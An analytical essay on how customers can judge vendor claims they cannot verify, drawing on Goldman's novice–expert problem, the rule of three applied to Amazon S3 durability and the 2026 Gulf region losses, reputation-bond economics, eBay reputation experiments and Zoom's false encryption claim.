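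When a vendor publishes its methods, outsiders can catch honest mistakes as well as lies. Without the inputs Backblaze published, readers couldn't see how much its eleven nines depend on its halved failure rate. A vendor with something to hide would be less likely to publish such details. But publication helps only if competent people check the work. Backblaze's faulty example for customers was also public, and a vendor that expects nobody to check its arithmetic can publish it with little risk.

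The owner should therefore weigh the statements on Amazon's page separately. If the claim about three zones were false, 0.1 seems a fair guess at the probability that Amazon would still make it. For the eleventh nine of durability, that probability seems closer to 0.9, mostly because Amazon could be sincerely wrong about how often machines fail together.

### Choosing among experts

The owner may also hear from people who disagree with the vendor, as when Pinboard called Amazon's claim dishonest. Goldman lists five sources of evidence a novice might use to decide which of two experts to believe: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge them (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

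Novices can make limited use of experts' arguments. Goldman thinks they usually cannot tell whether an expert's premises are true or support the conclusion. They can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, which he counts as some sign of greater expertise. He is wary of quick and polished answers, because a skilled debater can give them without knowing more. A sales page has no opposing expert, so the owner has to raise the objections. The owner could, for example, write to two vendors with Pinboard's objection that a storage company might go out of business, and compare their replies.

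A source's interests are often among the easiest things for a novice to find out. They give the owner a reason to prefer a disinterested engineer's word to Amazon's, but no reason to prefer Backblaze's, since Backblaze also sells storage. The owner can also consult appraisals, in the form of certificates and auditors' reports, but then has to ask who wrote them and who paid for them.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best source of evidence, because a claim that only experts can judge today may become obvious to everyone later. In 2000 ordinary people could not say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things must have knowledge that others lack. Similarly, a person who cannot repair an air-conditioning system can see that it works again after the repair. The owner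 of data stored in S3 can judge the service's availability this way, but not its durability, which is a credence quality.

### Customers who copy one another

Small firms probably rely on agreement more than any other evidence, though they tend to consult other customers rather than experts. The owner of a heating firm may feel that so many businesses cannot all be wrong if every other heating firm in town keeps its records with Amazon.

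Goldman shows that they can add almost nothing to one another. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. However many followers there are, a novice who has heard the guru has heard them all. The same reasoning applies to customers. Let H be the claim that the store is sound, X the fact that one firm has chosen it, and Y the fact that a second firm has chosen it too. The likelihood ratio for both choices together is

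P(X | H)/P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H)/P(Y | X and not H),

where the bar means "given". If the second firm always copies the first, it makes the same choice whether the store is sound or not, and the second fraction is 1/1. It need not copy every time. If it follows the first firm 80 per cent of the time in either case, the fraction is 0.8/0.8, which is still 1. The second choice counts only if it was more likely with a sound store than with an unsound one.

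Suppose a firm that investigates carefully would choose the store with probability 0.8 if it were sound and 0.4 if it were not, a ratio of 2. If ten such firms investigate separately and all choose the store, the combined ratio is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which raises the owner's confidence that the store is sound from 50 per cent to 99.9 per cent. If one firm investigates and nine copy it, the owner still sees ten satisfied customers, but the ratio stays at 2 and justifies only 67 per cent confidence.

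Firms that copy can still check a little for themselves. If each of the nine does so, and therefore follows the first firm with probability 0.8 when the store is sound and 0.7 when it is not, the ten choices together raise the owner's confidence that the store is sound to about 87 per cent. Goldman describes two ways a second opinion can deserve this extra weight. The second person may reach it independently, as a second eyewitness does, or may hear the first person's reasons and look for faults in them before agreeing. He adds that people in the same field often share an influence even if they never consult each other. Heating firms that read the same trade magazine might all have chosen Amazon because of one article.

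Copying can be sensible for each firm because it saves it an investigation, but the tenth firm then sees nine customers, only one of which investigated the vendor. Economists call this an informational cascade. A minority can therefore deserve more weight than a majority if its members are more reliable or reached their views more independently. The owner can get some idea of this by asking the other firms why they chose Amazon. If one of them deleted a file on purpose to see whether it could be recovered, its opinion should count for more than those of nine that signed up because everybody else had.

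## Reading a track record

Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence about experts, and S3 has a long one, dating from its opening in March 2006. A history without losses is stronger evidence when it contains many chances to fail and those chances were independent of one another.

### The rule of three

Suppose a product has had n independent chances to fail, which statisticians call trials, and has not failed once. If it fails with probability p on each trial, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The higher the failure rate, the less likely the record. Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would have produced so clean a record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate that survives is given by

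e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, n trials without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The probability that the rate is that low also depends on what the owner believed beforehand, so it need not be 95 per cent.

If the boiler firm's AI agent has issued 600 refunds without a mistake, the rule puts its error rate below 3/600, or one in 200. For durability, a trial is one object stored for one year, or an object-year. A firm that has kept 10,000 objects for five years without a loss has 50,000 object-years, so the rule puts its yearly loss rate below 6 in 100,000, which supports four nines (99.99% durability). The record barely helps to distinguish higher figures, since it is only 1.00005 times as likely with eleven nines as with nine.

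To support eleven nines, the firm would need 3/10⁻¹¹ = 3 × 10¹¹ object-years without a loss, which would take it 30 million years. A customer with 10 million objects would need 30,000 years.

### Why testing runs out

Engineers faced this problem before companies sold cloud storage. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that some safety-critical systems were required to have a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour. In response, they wrote *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), submitted in 1990, to examine whether anyone could show that a system met such a requirement.

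By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10⁹ hours would take 3 × 10⁹ hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would shorten this to 342 years, but only if the copies met different circumstances, because identical programs given identical inputs fail together. Showing a rate below one failure in 1,000 hours is feasible, since it takes 3,000 hours without a failure, or about four months.

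Starting from a prior belief doesn't help much. If an engineer initially considers every failure rate equally likely, then after t hours without a failure, the probability of getting through another s hours is t/(t + s). A system that has run for a year without a failure therefore has even odds of lasting another year. An engineer who wants better odds, or the same odds over a longer period, needs evidence from outside the test.

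Butler and Finelli (1993) came to the same conclusion at NASA's Langley Research Center in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They found that the standard statistical methods require an excessive amount of testing. They also found that reliability growth models, which use the lengthening gaps between failures to predict how reliable a program will become as engineers repair it, do not remove this requirement.

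Fault-tolerant software, in which several teams write separate versions of a program so that one can cover for another, does not reduce the testing needed to demonstrate high reliability. The method assumes that the versions fail independently. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail in a given hour is one in 10 billion. But showing by experiment that joint failures are that rare would take as much testing as showing that a single program is that reliable. Backblaze's calculation for its drives has the same weakness.

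Littlewood and Strigini considered whether engineers could combine test results with models of a system's structure and evidence of good engineering practice. They agreed that a combination could establish higher reliability than any one source could, but not enough to solve the problem. They advised engineers to accept that nobody knew how to validate such figures for complex software.

One reply is that some programs have few enough inputs to test them all. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) describes a test environment that ran 320 cases a second on each core of an ordinary computer. At that rate, one core can test a million inputs in 52 minutes. This may be enough for a small program that decides when to shut down a machine, but a storage service has far too many possible sequences of events to test. The DynamoDB bug that Amazon's model checker found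 took at least 35 steps to appear. If only ten things could happen at each step, there would be 10³⁵ sequences to try.

Schneidewind (1997) is more optimistic about prediction. In *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software*, he combined reliability predictions with safety criteria, risk analysis and rules for when to stop testing, and argued that this could increase trust in the Space Shuttle's flight software. He may well be right, but a method can justify more trust without showing that the failure rate is as low as 10⁻⁹.

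Another reply is to change the design so that it needs less evidence. *Design for Validation* recommends building systems whose reliability doesn't depend directly on quantities that nobody can measure accurately. The eleven nines depend on one such quantity, which is how often machines fail together. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes how the right structure can give a strong result with simple arithmetic. In the usual version, a complex program is paired with one so much simpler that it may have no faults. If tests show that the complex program fails once in 10,000 uses, and an assessor puts the chance of any fault in the simple one at one in 1,000, the pair should fail at most once in 10 million uses. The assessor still has to justify the one in 1,000, but that is much easier to argue for than one in a billion.

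In 1996, Strigini and Fenton still thought it impossible to soundly demonstrate very high dependability before software went into operation (*Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*). Amazon S3 went into operation twenty years ago, and its use since then has provided far more trials than any test laboratory could have run.

### The evidence Amazon holds

AWS's *Twenty years of Amazon S3 and building what's next* (2026) gives the latest count of stored objects, more than 500 trillion. At that size, Amazon accumulates at least 5 × 10¹⁴ object-years every year, so it takes a little over five hours to reach the 3 × 10¹¹ needed to support eleven nines. If Amazon lost no objects for a whole year, the rule of three would put the loss rate below 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ and support fourteen nines. These calculations treat each object as a separate trial.

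Even if S3 met the target exactly, it would still lose objects. At a loss rate of 10⁻¹¹ a year, 500 trillion objects would mean 5,000 losses annually, or about 14 a day. A customer with 10,000 objects would almost certainly never be affected. In the same anniversary post, AWS also states a stricter aim of operating S3 so that it loses nothing. It says it uses the eleven nines goal to decide how many redundant copies to keep and how much capacity to set aside for replacing them.

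Amazon is in a good position to know how many objects it loses. AWS says that programs it calls auditors continuously inspect every byte in S3 and start repairs at the first sign of damage. AWS does not say in the post how many objects the auditors have found beyond repair. The boiler firm could not tell whether the number was zero, 14 a day or 1,400 a day, because its own files would almost certainly be intact in each case.

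Amazon's silence about its losses should count against it, but only a little. By the same reasoning that applied to silence about the eleven nines, a vendor with a perfect record would seem to have good reason to publish it. But after publishing a count of zero, a single later loss would become news, so a cautious lawyer might advise against publishing even after twenty years without a loss.

### The data losses in the Gulf

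The worst known failure in S3's record came from a war. At about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time on 1 March 2026, objects struck a data centre in AWS's region in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and started a fire. Firefighters cut power to the building and its generators, which disabled one of the region's three availability zones. In its public status log, AWS (2026) at first mentioned only a localised power problem, and took almost five hours to report that anything had hit the building. That evening, AWS would neither confirm nor deny to Reuters that retaliatory strikes had caused the damage, The Stack reported.

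S3 kept working normally without the zone, as AWS had designed it to. Late that night, AWS posted notices about three minutes apart of new errors in the UAE and of errors in one zone of its Bahrain region. A second zone in the UAE had lost power, and S3 requests to store or retrieve data in that region began to fail at a high rate. On 2 March AWS attributed the damage to drones, which had hit two of its buildings in the UAE and landed close to one in Bahrain. Water from the firefighting had done further damage. AWS advised customers in both countries to back up their data elsewhere and consider moving.

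By 3 March customers in the UAE could store new objects and read them back, but AWS could not fully restore access to older objects without repairing its buildings. It then stopped posting regular public updates and sent further news directly to affected customers. In April a second zone failed in Bahrain, and the whole region became unavailable. In notices at the end of that month, AWS said it had suspended charges in both regions and expected repairs to take several months.

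AWS issued its next public notices on 15 September. For Bahrain, it said it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data hosted exclusively in this Region". The damage spanned several zones and exceeded what its regional services were designed to withstand, and AWS had exhausted every option for recovering what customers had not already moved. For the UAE, it said it could not restore access to resources and data held only in the zone that the first strike had hit. It was still trying to recover the region's shared resources and what was in the other two zones.

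AWS named no service in either notice, so it is unclear which data it meant, but its list of affected services includes S3 for both regions. Standard S3 storage spreads each object across the zones of one region, so a standard object with no copy outside Bahrain fits the description of data held exclusively there and is presumably lost. AWS's wording for the UAE fits One Zone storage, which AWS had warned could be destroyed along with its zone, but not standard storage. If the disks in the remaining UAE zones are readable, AWS should be able to recover standard objects, because standard storage is designed to withstand the loss of one zone.

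AWS has not said how many objects or customers it could not help. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* calls the loss permanent, which goes slightly further than AWS's phrase. Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026) repeats AWS's statement that most customers in Bahrain had moved before the region went down. Those customers had several weeks' warning between the first damaged zone and the second, unlike customers whose disks fail without notice.

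### Whether the claim failed

Amazon's durability claim failed badly under its own 2010 definition, which counted losses from any cause. At the target rate, all of S3 would lose about 5,000 objects a year. If one firm had 10,000 standard objects stored only in Bahrain, losing them would equal two years of losses at that rate. If customers left even a billion objects there, the losses would equal 200,000 years' worth.

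AWS's defence is that the event fell outside the assumptions behind its claim. It describes S3 as designed to survive the loss of one zone, and Bahrain lost two. AWS had stated this limit in its notice of 2 March, weeks before the second Bahrain zone failed, so it did not invent the limit to excuse that loss. The first day in the UAE counts in favour of the design, because S3 kept working after a fire disabled a zone. Customers could also see from the agreement that AWS did not accept liability for war.

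The defence works for the current design claim but is weaker for the older one. In 2010 Amazon said that standard storage could withstand the loss of data in two facilities at the same time. AWS reported damage to one building in Bahrain in March. If the April damage was also confined to one building, Bahrain suffered a loss that Amazon had once said S3 would survive, but AWS has not said how many buildings it lost there.

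A buyer would use the two readings for different questions. AWS's engineers appear to have built what they described, so an engineer comparing storage designs has little reason to think worse of S3. The boiler firm wants to know how likely its records are to exist next year. The eleven-nines figure was a wrong estimate of that in Bahrain, and it was never a good estimate anywhere, because it left out the events most likely to destroy every copy at once.

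### Counting independent trials

A service with 5 × 10¹⁴ object-years of experience a year could be so wrong about the risk because the rule of three requires independent trials, and the objects in a region are not independent if one event can destroy them all. A million objects that survive a year in the same buildings provide a lot of evidence about disk failures, but only one year of evidence about whatever might destroy the buildings.

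For that kind of event, the right unit is the region-year, one region operating for one year. AWS had 39 regions in March 2026, when S3 was twenty years old, so the record contains at most 39 × 20 = 780 region-years. The true number must be much lower, because S3 began with three data centres and AWS added regions over time. If it added them at a steady pace, the total would be about 400.

If no region permanently lost its data before 2026, a record of 780 region-years puts the yearly chance of losing a region below 3/780, or 0.4 per cent. With 400 region-years, the bound is about 0.75 per cent. So even before the war, S3's whole history supported only two nines against the loss of a region. For causes that could affect every region together, such as a faulty software update that AWS installed everywhere or the collapse of the company, the record contains only twenty trials.

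| What one event could destroy | Independent trials without a failure | Highest yearly failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 5 × 10¹⁴, if Amazon loses nothing in a year | 0.0000000000006% |
| One region | at most 780, before 2026 | 0.4% |
| The whole service | 20 | 14% |

The rule gives an approximate 15 per cent for the last row, and the exact figure for twenty trials is 14 per cent. Nobody sensible would put the yearly risk of S3 disappearing that high. People believe it is lower because of what they know about Amazon's finances and engineering, not because of the record.

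Counting the loss of Bahrain, one failure in 780 region-years gives an estimated rate of about 0.13 per cent a year for a region, and one in 400 gives 0.25 per cent. With one failure, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.74, the value of m for which e^(−m)(1 + m) = 0.05, and the upper bounds are 0.6 and 1.2 per cent. Even the lowest of these rates is more than 100 million times the 10⁻¹¹ in the target. An individual customer's risk is smaller if the customer has time to move, as most in Bahrain did.

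Region-years are not fully independent either. The same war damaged both Gulf regions, and trouble in each appeared on AWS's status page within minutes. A Bahrain customer who had kept a second copy of their data in the UAE could have lost both copies to the war. AWS advised customers to move to the United States, Europe or Asia Pacific, subject to any legal limits on where they could keep data.

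AWS argues in its anniversary post that size makes S3 more reliable because customers' demands become less correlated as it grows. That is plausible for traffic, since customers rarely all become busy at once. But adding customers to a region does not make their data less likely to be lost together if a data center burns.

### Choosing the right record

A boiler firm with its data in Ireland might reasonably ask why it should count Bahrain at all. Statisticians call the cases used to calculate a rate the reference class, and regions under attack seem to belong in one of their own. The attack was also deliberate. According to The Free Press Journal's *Amazon Says Some Data From Iran-Damaged AWS Facilities In Bahrain & UAE*, Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had chosen the Bahrain site because of Amazon's ties to US military operations. Placing buildings several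 kilometres apart protects them from sharing a fire or a flood, but much less from an attacker who wants to hit both.

The 37 regions outside the Gulf have a clean record and a bound of about 0.4 per cent at best. For regions at war, the record is too short to give a useful rate, but the loss of one of the two Gulf regions and part of the other is reason enough for a customer to leave. An average across all 39 would overstate the risk in Ireland and greatly understate it in the Gulf in March 2026.

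But a vendor could also excuse any failure by splitting the record afterwards. It could put a fire in a separate class of regions with fires, and a bug in a class of regions running that version, and the remaining record would always be clean. The split is fair only if a customer could have known, before the loss, which class a region was in. After 1 March, it was obvious which class Bahrain was in. Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* also reports that Iran had warned, days before the Guard claimed an attack on an AWS building in Bahrain, that it might target US companies in the Gulf. A customer who chose the region several years earlier would have had to estimate the chance of a war during the whole time it meant to stay. The firm in Ireland has to do the same, though its estimate should be much lower.

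The product can change as well as its surroundings. AWS says that since 2006 it has moved S3 through several generations of disks and storage systems and rewritten all the code that handles a request. It offers this as evidence of continuity, since customers' old programs still work and their old data is still there. This shows that AWS can replace a system without losing what is in it. But most of S3's twenty-year record comes from software that no longer runs, and a bug introduced last month has had only a month to appear.

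At Amazon's scale, a month is plenty of time to discover a common fault, but the boiler firm will find it harder to detect faults in its agent. If the developer replaced the underlying model after the first 560 of the firm's 600 refunds, only 40 trials concern the current model, and the bound rises from 0.5 per cent to about 7 per cent. The earlier refunds are still some evidence if the new model resembles the old one, but the firm cannot judge how closely it does.

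All these calculations hold only if somebody would have noticed every failure. If the chance of noticing each failure is d, a clean record of n trials supports a bound of 3/(dn) instead of 3/n. Suppose the boiler firm would notice only one in 100 lost files, because it seldom opens old repair histories. Its 50,000 object-years then count as only 500, and the bound on its loss rate rises from 0.006 per cent to 0.6 per cent. Asking other customers doesn't help much if they don't open their old files either, and it will probably miss any firm that closed after losing its records.

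The boiler firm could improve d by running a program once a year to compare every file with its fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents and recorded when the firm stored it. Amazon's auditors do something similar for the whole of S3, but they might miss some losses. A program that inspects stored bytes can find a damaged object, but if a fault has also removed the object from the index, the program may have no sign that the object existed. The customer's own list of files would reveal the loss, unless the only copy of the list was in S3.

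## Judging whether reputation gives the vendor reason to perform

Even a complete record of S3 would only show the boiler firm's owner how carefully Amazon has worked so far. Next year Amazon could save money by keeping fewer spare disks or taking longer to replace broken ones, and the firm would probably never notice. The owner needs to know whether Amazon would lose more than it saved by doing this.

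### Reputation as a bond

Economists treat a vendor's good name as a kind of bond, which the vendor forfeits if customers catch it cheating. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when the threat of losing customers is enough to keep a vendor honest. They assumed no court would enforce the vendor's promises and its managers placed no value on honesty. They also assumed customers told one another everything, so a vendor that cheated one customer lost them all.

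Even under those conditions, a vendor will cheat if competition has pushed its price down to the cost of good work. It then has no future profit to lose, and supplying poor work at the same price would bring an immediate one. Customers who want good work must therefore pay more than it costs, a premium Klein and Leffler compare to "protection money".

Rivals cannot undercut this price, because customers who understand the problem will not believe a vendor that charges less. Rivals instead compete by spending money on things that would be worthless without their good name, such as logos, expensive signs and carpets cut to fit one particular shop. This spending uses up the extra profit and serves as collateral. Advertising can work the same way, even if the celebrity in it has never used the product, because it shows customers that the vendor has spent a lot and needs years of sales to recover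 it. Klein and Leffler report that unbranded products had 7 per cent of the ordinary aspirin market but only 1 per cent of the children's aspirin market. They take this as a sign that people pay more for assurance when poor quality would do more harm, though it might also show that advertising easily persuades worried parents.

A very low price should therefore make the boiler firm a little suspicious. Klein and Leffler concede that a high price may only mean that the vendor is inefficient, so it is less reassuring than it looks. Amazon's data centres are collateral only to the extent that Amazon could not sell or repurpose them if its storage customers left.

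### Deriving the condition

Suppose a vendor earns a profit of π a year if it performs, and cutting quality for a year saves it g. Customers find out by the end of that year with probability d, and if they do, they all leave for good. The vendor values a dollar received next year at δ dollars today, where δ is its discount factor.

A vendor that always performs earns

π + δπ + δ²π + … = π/(1 − δ).

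All but the first year's profit is worth δπ/(1 − δ) today. A vendor that cheats for one year and then performs keeps that future profit only if nobody finds out, so it can expect

π + g + (1 − d)δπ/(1 − δ).

Performing pays at least as well as cheating if

g ≤ dδπ/(1 − δ).

The same condition applies to a vendor that plans to cheat every year until it is caught, because it faces the same choice each year.

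If π = 10 and δ = 0.9, the vendor's future profit is worth 90. If customers have an even chance of catching it cheating (d = 0.5), reputation will stop it from cheating to save anything up to 45, or four and a half years' profit. If the chance is one per cent (d = 0.01), the limit falls to 0.9, less than a tenth of one year's profit. Reputation therefore protects customers least where failure is hardest to see. It gives Amazon a strong reason to keep S3 fast but a much weaker one to keep it durable, because durability is a credence quality.

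Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, a working paper that he published in revised form in 1983, reached an equivalent result by asking how large a margin customers must pay to deter cheating. The margin must be at least rg/d, where r is the interest rate, g is what the vendor saves each year by cheating, and d is the chance that customers notice. At an interest rate of about 11 per cent, which corresponds to a discount factor of 0.9, a vendor that could save 10 a year by cheating needs a margin of 1.1 if customers are certain to notice. If they have a one per cent chance of noticing, it needs a margin of 111, which few customers would pay. Shapiro gives safety features as an example of something customers may be unable to judge even after buying.

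Delay has a similar effect. If customers always find out but take n years, the margin must be (1 + r)ⁿ − 1 times the saving. A ten-year delay raises the required margin from 1.1 to 18.7. The boiler firm could easily take that long to discover a lost file.

In practice, d depends on four steps happening in turn. Someone has to notice the failure, trace it to the vendor and tell other customers, who then have to believe it. If each step has an even chance, d is only about 0.06, and the limit in the example falls to 5.6.

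The condition also applies only when a vendor knows it is cutting corners. If Amazon's engineers underestimate how often machines fail together, they won't realize they are providing less protection than they should. Concern for Amazon's reputation won't correct their estimate, though it may give them a reason to check it again.

### Encapsulated interest

The political theorist Russell Hardin based an account of trust on much the same incentive. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), he argued that one person trusts another when he thinks the other has an interest in taking his interests seriously, usually because the other wants their relationship to continue. Hardin called this encapsulated interest, since the trusted person's interests come to include some of the truster's. Having the same interests is not enough, since two passengers on a ship can both want it to stay afloat without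 caring about each other.

Hardin illustrates the weakness of such trust with a story from *The Brothers Karamazov*. An officer in charge of army funds repeatedly lends them to a merchant called Trifonov, who always returns them with interest and a gift. When the officer is about to lose his post and asks for the last loan back, Trifonov denies ever having received any money. He had repaid the earlier loans because he expected more.

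On Baier's account, which requires goodwill, the officer only relied on Trifonov and never trusted him. The boiler firm doesn't need to settle that dispute, because it only needs to predict what Amazon will do, and Hardin's account helps by focusing on Amazon's interests. Amazon would hardly notice losing a customer who pays $50 a month, so it has reason to care about the firm's files mainly because other customers might hear if it lost them. The firm therefore has to depend on publicity, whereas a large bank might have a relationship with Amazon that both sides want to keep.

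### What a good name earned on eBay

The bond works only if customers pay more for a good name, and Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues tested whether they do in *The value of reputation on eBay* (2006). One of the researchers, John Swanson, sold vintage postcards on eBay and had a net score of more than 2,000 from buyers' ratings, with a single negative. He opened seven new accounts and prepared 200 pairs of similar lots. He sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his established name and the other under a new one. He gave buyers the same service from every account, so any difference in the results should have come from the name.

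After discarding two pairs that Swanson had listed at mismatched prices, the researchers found that the established account sold 63 per cent of its lots and the new accounts sold 56 per cent. They estimated that buyers would pay the established seller 8.1 per cent more, or about $1.23 on a typical lot of $14.99. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 per cent less to 19 per cent more. Some of the premium may have come from Swanson's former customers, who bid more often on the established account's lots.

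A premium of this size could still keep a seller honest. If Swanson kept a buyer's $14.99, sent nothing and lost his reputation, he could open a new account and keep trading, but without the premium of $1.23 a sale. After 13 sales he would have lost more than he gained by cheating, and he typically listed dozens of items a week. This assumes that one cheated buyer could ruin his reputation.

A second experiment casts doubt on that assumption. The researchers bought lots from three of the new accounts and left one or two complaints about each, saying that the goods were not as described. Swanson then sold 35 more pairs of lots through accounts with and without complaints. The accounts with complaints sold 14 lots and the others sold 16, and the amount buyers were willing to pay did not differ measurably. The sample was small, and the complaints were brief and came from buyers with no history.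 But Resnick and colleagues suspect that most bidders never saw the complaints, because eBay then displayed only the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones, and reading a complaint took an extra click.

The experiment measured the reward for a good reputation, but the researchers say they cannot tell whether it matches the cost of earning one. The experiment also involved goods that buyers could inspect on delivery. If public complaints about postcards had no visible effect, the boiler firm should not assume that a storage company would lose many customers over a hard-to-find report of lost files in a technical forum.

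### How reputations wear away

A long good record can weaken the incentive to perform. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) studies a vendor that deals with a long succession of customers, each of whom sees past results but not how carefully the vendor worked. Careful work sometimes turns out badly, and careless work sometimes turns out well. Customers think the vendor may be one that always takes care, but it is in fact an ordinary vendor that weighs its profits. In one example, when a customer trusts it, the vendor earns 2 from careful work and 3 from careless work.

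Suppose that careful work produces a bad month 10 per cent of the time and careless work 20 per cent. A bad month then halves the odds that the vendor is careful. A new customer who was 50 per cent sure that the vendor was careful would drop to 33 per cent, but one who was 99.9 per cent sure would still be 99.8 per cent sure. A vendor with an excellent reputation therefore loses almost nothing by being careless for a month, and it can reason the same way the next month. If it were careless every month, customers who began at 99.9 per cent would take about 13 years, on average, to fall to 50 per cent.

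Cripps and colleagues prove that when customers see a vendor's conduct imperfectly, they will almost surely learn eventually what kind of vendor it is. The vendor therefore cannot keep a reputation forever if the conduct behind it goes against its immediate interest. It could if customers saw its conduct perfectly, because a single lapse would expose the vendor.

The proof describes what happens eventually, which may take a very long time. It also requires that customers could tell careful from careless work if they saw enough results, but the boiler firm will never see enough to judge S3's durability. And it assumes that the vendor's character is fixed at the start. The researchers suggest that reputations can last if customers always have some reason to wonder whether the vendor has changed, for example because new managers have taken over. The boiler firm therefore has reason to watch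 recent results and changes of ownership, even after a vendor has had twenty good years. A vendor has less reason to keep performing well if customers stop checking because of its good record.

### Zoom's encryption claim

Zoom, the video-calling company, made a false claim for years, and its customers then had a chance to punish it. Since at least 2016, it had told users that it offered "end-to-end, 256-bit encryption". End-to-end encryption means that only the people in a conversation can read it, not the company that carries it. Few users could have checked the claim, since a call looks and sounds the same either way.

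On 31 March 2020, The Intercept (2020) reported that Zoom meetings were not end-to-end encrypted, although Zoom had said they were on its website, in a security white paper and in the app. Zoom used transport encryption, which protects a call between users and Zoom's servers but does not prevent the company from accessing it. Zoom replied that it had never built a mechanism to decrypt live meetings for the authorities. *Move Fast and Roll Your Own Crypto* (2020) explains that Citizen Lab's researchers examined the encryption themselves because Zoom's statements conflicted and left out how it worked.

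The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with Zoom on 9 November 2020. It alleged that Zoom had kept cryptographic keys that could have let it access customers' meetings, and had used weaker encryption than it promised. It also alleged that Zoom had left some recorded meetings unencrypted on its servers for up to 60 days, although it had told customers that it encrypted them immediately. The FTC further alleged that Zoom had secretly installed software on Macs that bypassed a safeguard in Apple's browser. Because Zoom settled, the FTC did not have to prove these allegations.

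Under the proposed terms, Zoom had to set up a security programme, submit it to an independent assessment every two years and stop misrepresenting its security. The commissioners accepted the settlement by three votes to two. LexBlog's *FTC Announces Settlement With Zoom Regarding Data Security Practices* (2020) reports that the two dissenters objected that it did too little to compensate misled users or hold the company to account.

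Customers do not seem to have punished Zoom much either. According to the FTC, its user base grew from 10 million in December 2019 to 300 million in April 2020, the month after The Intercept's report. Good Morning America reported that by the time of the settlement, Zoom's share price had risen more than 400 per cent since the start of the year. Its revenue for the year to January 2021 was about $2.65 billion, more than four times the previous year's.

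The pandemic had forced schools, families and businesses to meet by video, so the disclosure may have slowed Zoom's growth without that showing in these figures. Many customers may also have cared more about reliable calls than about who held the encryption keys, although Zoom had advertised its encryption as a reason to choose it. And they had suffered no obvious harm. Fortune (2020) noted that the FTC did not say hackers had exploited the flaws. But a vendor deciding whether to make a similar claim would see that Zoom had made it for about four years and then quadrupled its sales.

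Publicity did have some effect on Zoom's conduct. According to JD Supra's *FTC Announces Settlement With Zoom*, the misrepresentation alleged by the FTC ended in April 2020, so Zoom seems to have corrected within weeks a claim it had made for years. But the FTC was already investigating Zoom by then. Law360's *FTC, Zoom Reach Deal To Settle Claims Over Security Failings* (2020) reports that the investigation had lasted more than a year by November, so it is hard to tell whether Zoom was more worried about its customers or the regulator.

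### What weakens the bond

The condition derived earlier applies when every customer leaves a vendor caught cheating. If the vendor instead loses only a share s of its future profit, the limit becomes sdδπ/(1 − δ). With a 50% chance of being caught, losing a tenth of future profit rather than all of it lowers the limit from 45 to 4.5. For Zoom, the share lost looks close to zero.

Customers cannot punish a vendor by leaving if they have nowhere better to go. Three companies dominate the cloud market, and if customers suspect all three of the same fault, each may lose some customers and gain others from its rivals. But a dominant company usually has a larger margin to lose, so concentration can either weaken or strengthen its reason to perform. Rasmusen (2012) argues that a firm can use its reputation in one market to vouch for its products in another only if it has a monopoly on at least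 one product. Klein and Leffler are more optimistic. They think a company that sells many products needs a smaller margin on each, provided that customers who are cheated on one buy less of all of them. The boiler firm might ask whether shoppers would stop buying from Amazon's store because S3 had lost someone's files.

Switching costs protect a vendor even when good alternatives exist. Suppose moving its records would cost the boiler firm $1,000 in staff time, and that after bad news about its vendor, the firm values a rival's service at $10 a month more than the vendor's. The move would take more than eight years to pay for itself, so the firm will probably stay. New customers have no such costs, so a vendor that depends on attracting them has more to lose from bad news than one that relies on existing customers.

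A vendor that expects to fail has little future profit to protect. If the vendor in the example has an even chance of surviving each year, its effective discount factor drops from 0.9 to 0.45, and with d = 0.5 the limit falls from 45 to about 4. Klein and Leffler show that the bond fails if everybody knows the date on which the vendor will close. The vendor will cheat in its last year, so customers will not pay extra that year. That leaves it with nothing to lose by cheating the year before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year. If nobody knows the date, the bond can hold for a while. A healthy company can be in the same position with a product it plans to discontinue, unless customers would hold the failure against its other products.

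A race for market share makes cheating more tempting. Suppose that by skipping some tests, a vendor could launch early and raise its chance of dominating the market by 20 percentage points, and that dominance would be worth 300. The expected gain is 60, which exceeds the limit of 45. Klein and Leffler give a reason to expect the opposite, since a growing company has more future sales to lose and so needs a smaller margin to keep it honest. Much depends on when the fault is discovered. If customers are still choosing, the vendor could lose the race, but once they have settled in, switching costs make them less likely to leave.

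Software makes such races easier to run, because a vendor can supply many more customers at little extra cost. In Klein and Leffler's model, at an interest rate of 5 per cent, no price is high enough to keep a vendor honest if cheating would let it increase its output more than about 20 times before customers found out. Manufacturers seemed unlikely to reach that limit in 1981, but Zoom's user base grew thirtyfold in four months.

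Reputation also gives a vendor only a weak reason to perform when the harm falls on people who are not its customers. If the boiler firm's AI agent sends a household's address to a thief, the household cannot take its business away from the agent's developer, because it was never the developer's customer. It can switch to another boiler firm, and the first firm may then complain to the developer or cancel its subscription. But if the household never learns how the thief got the address, neither company loses any business.

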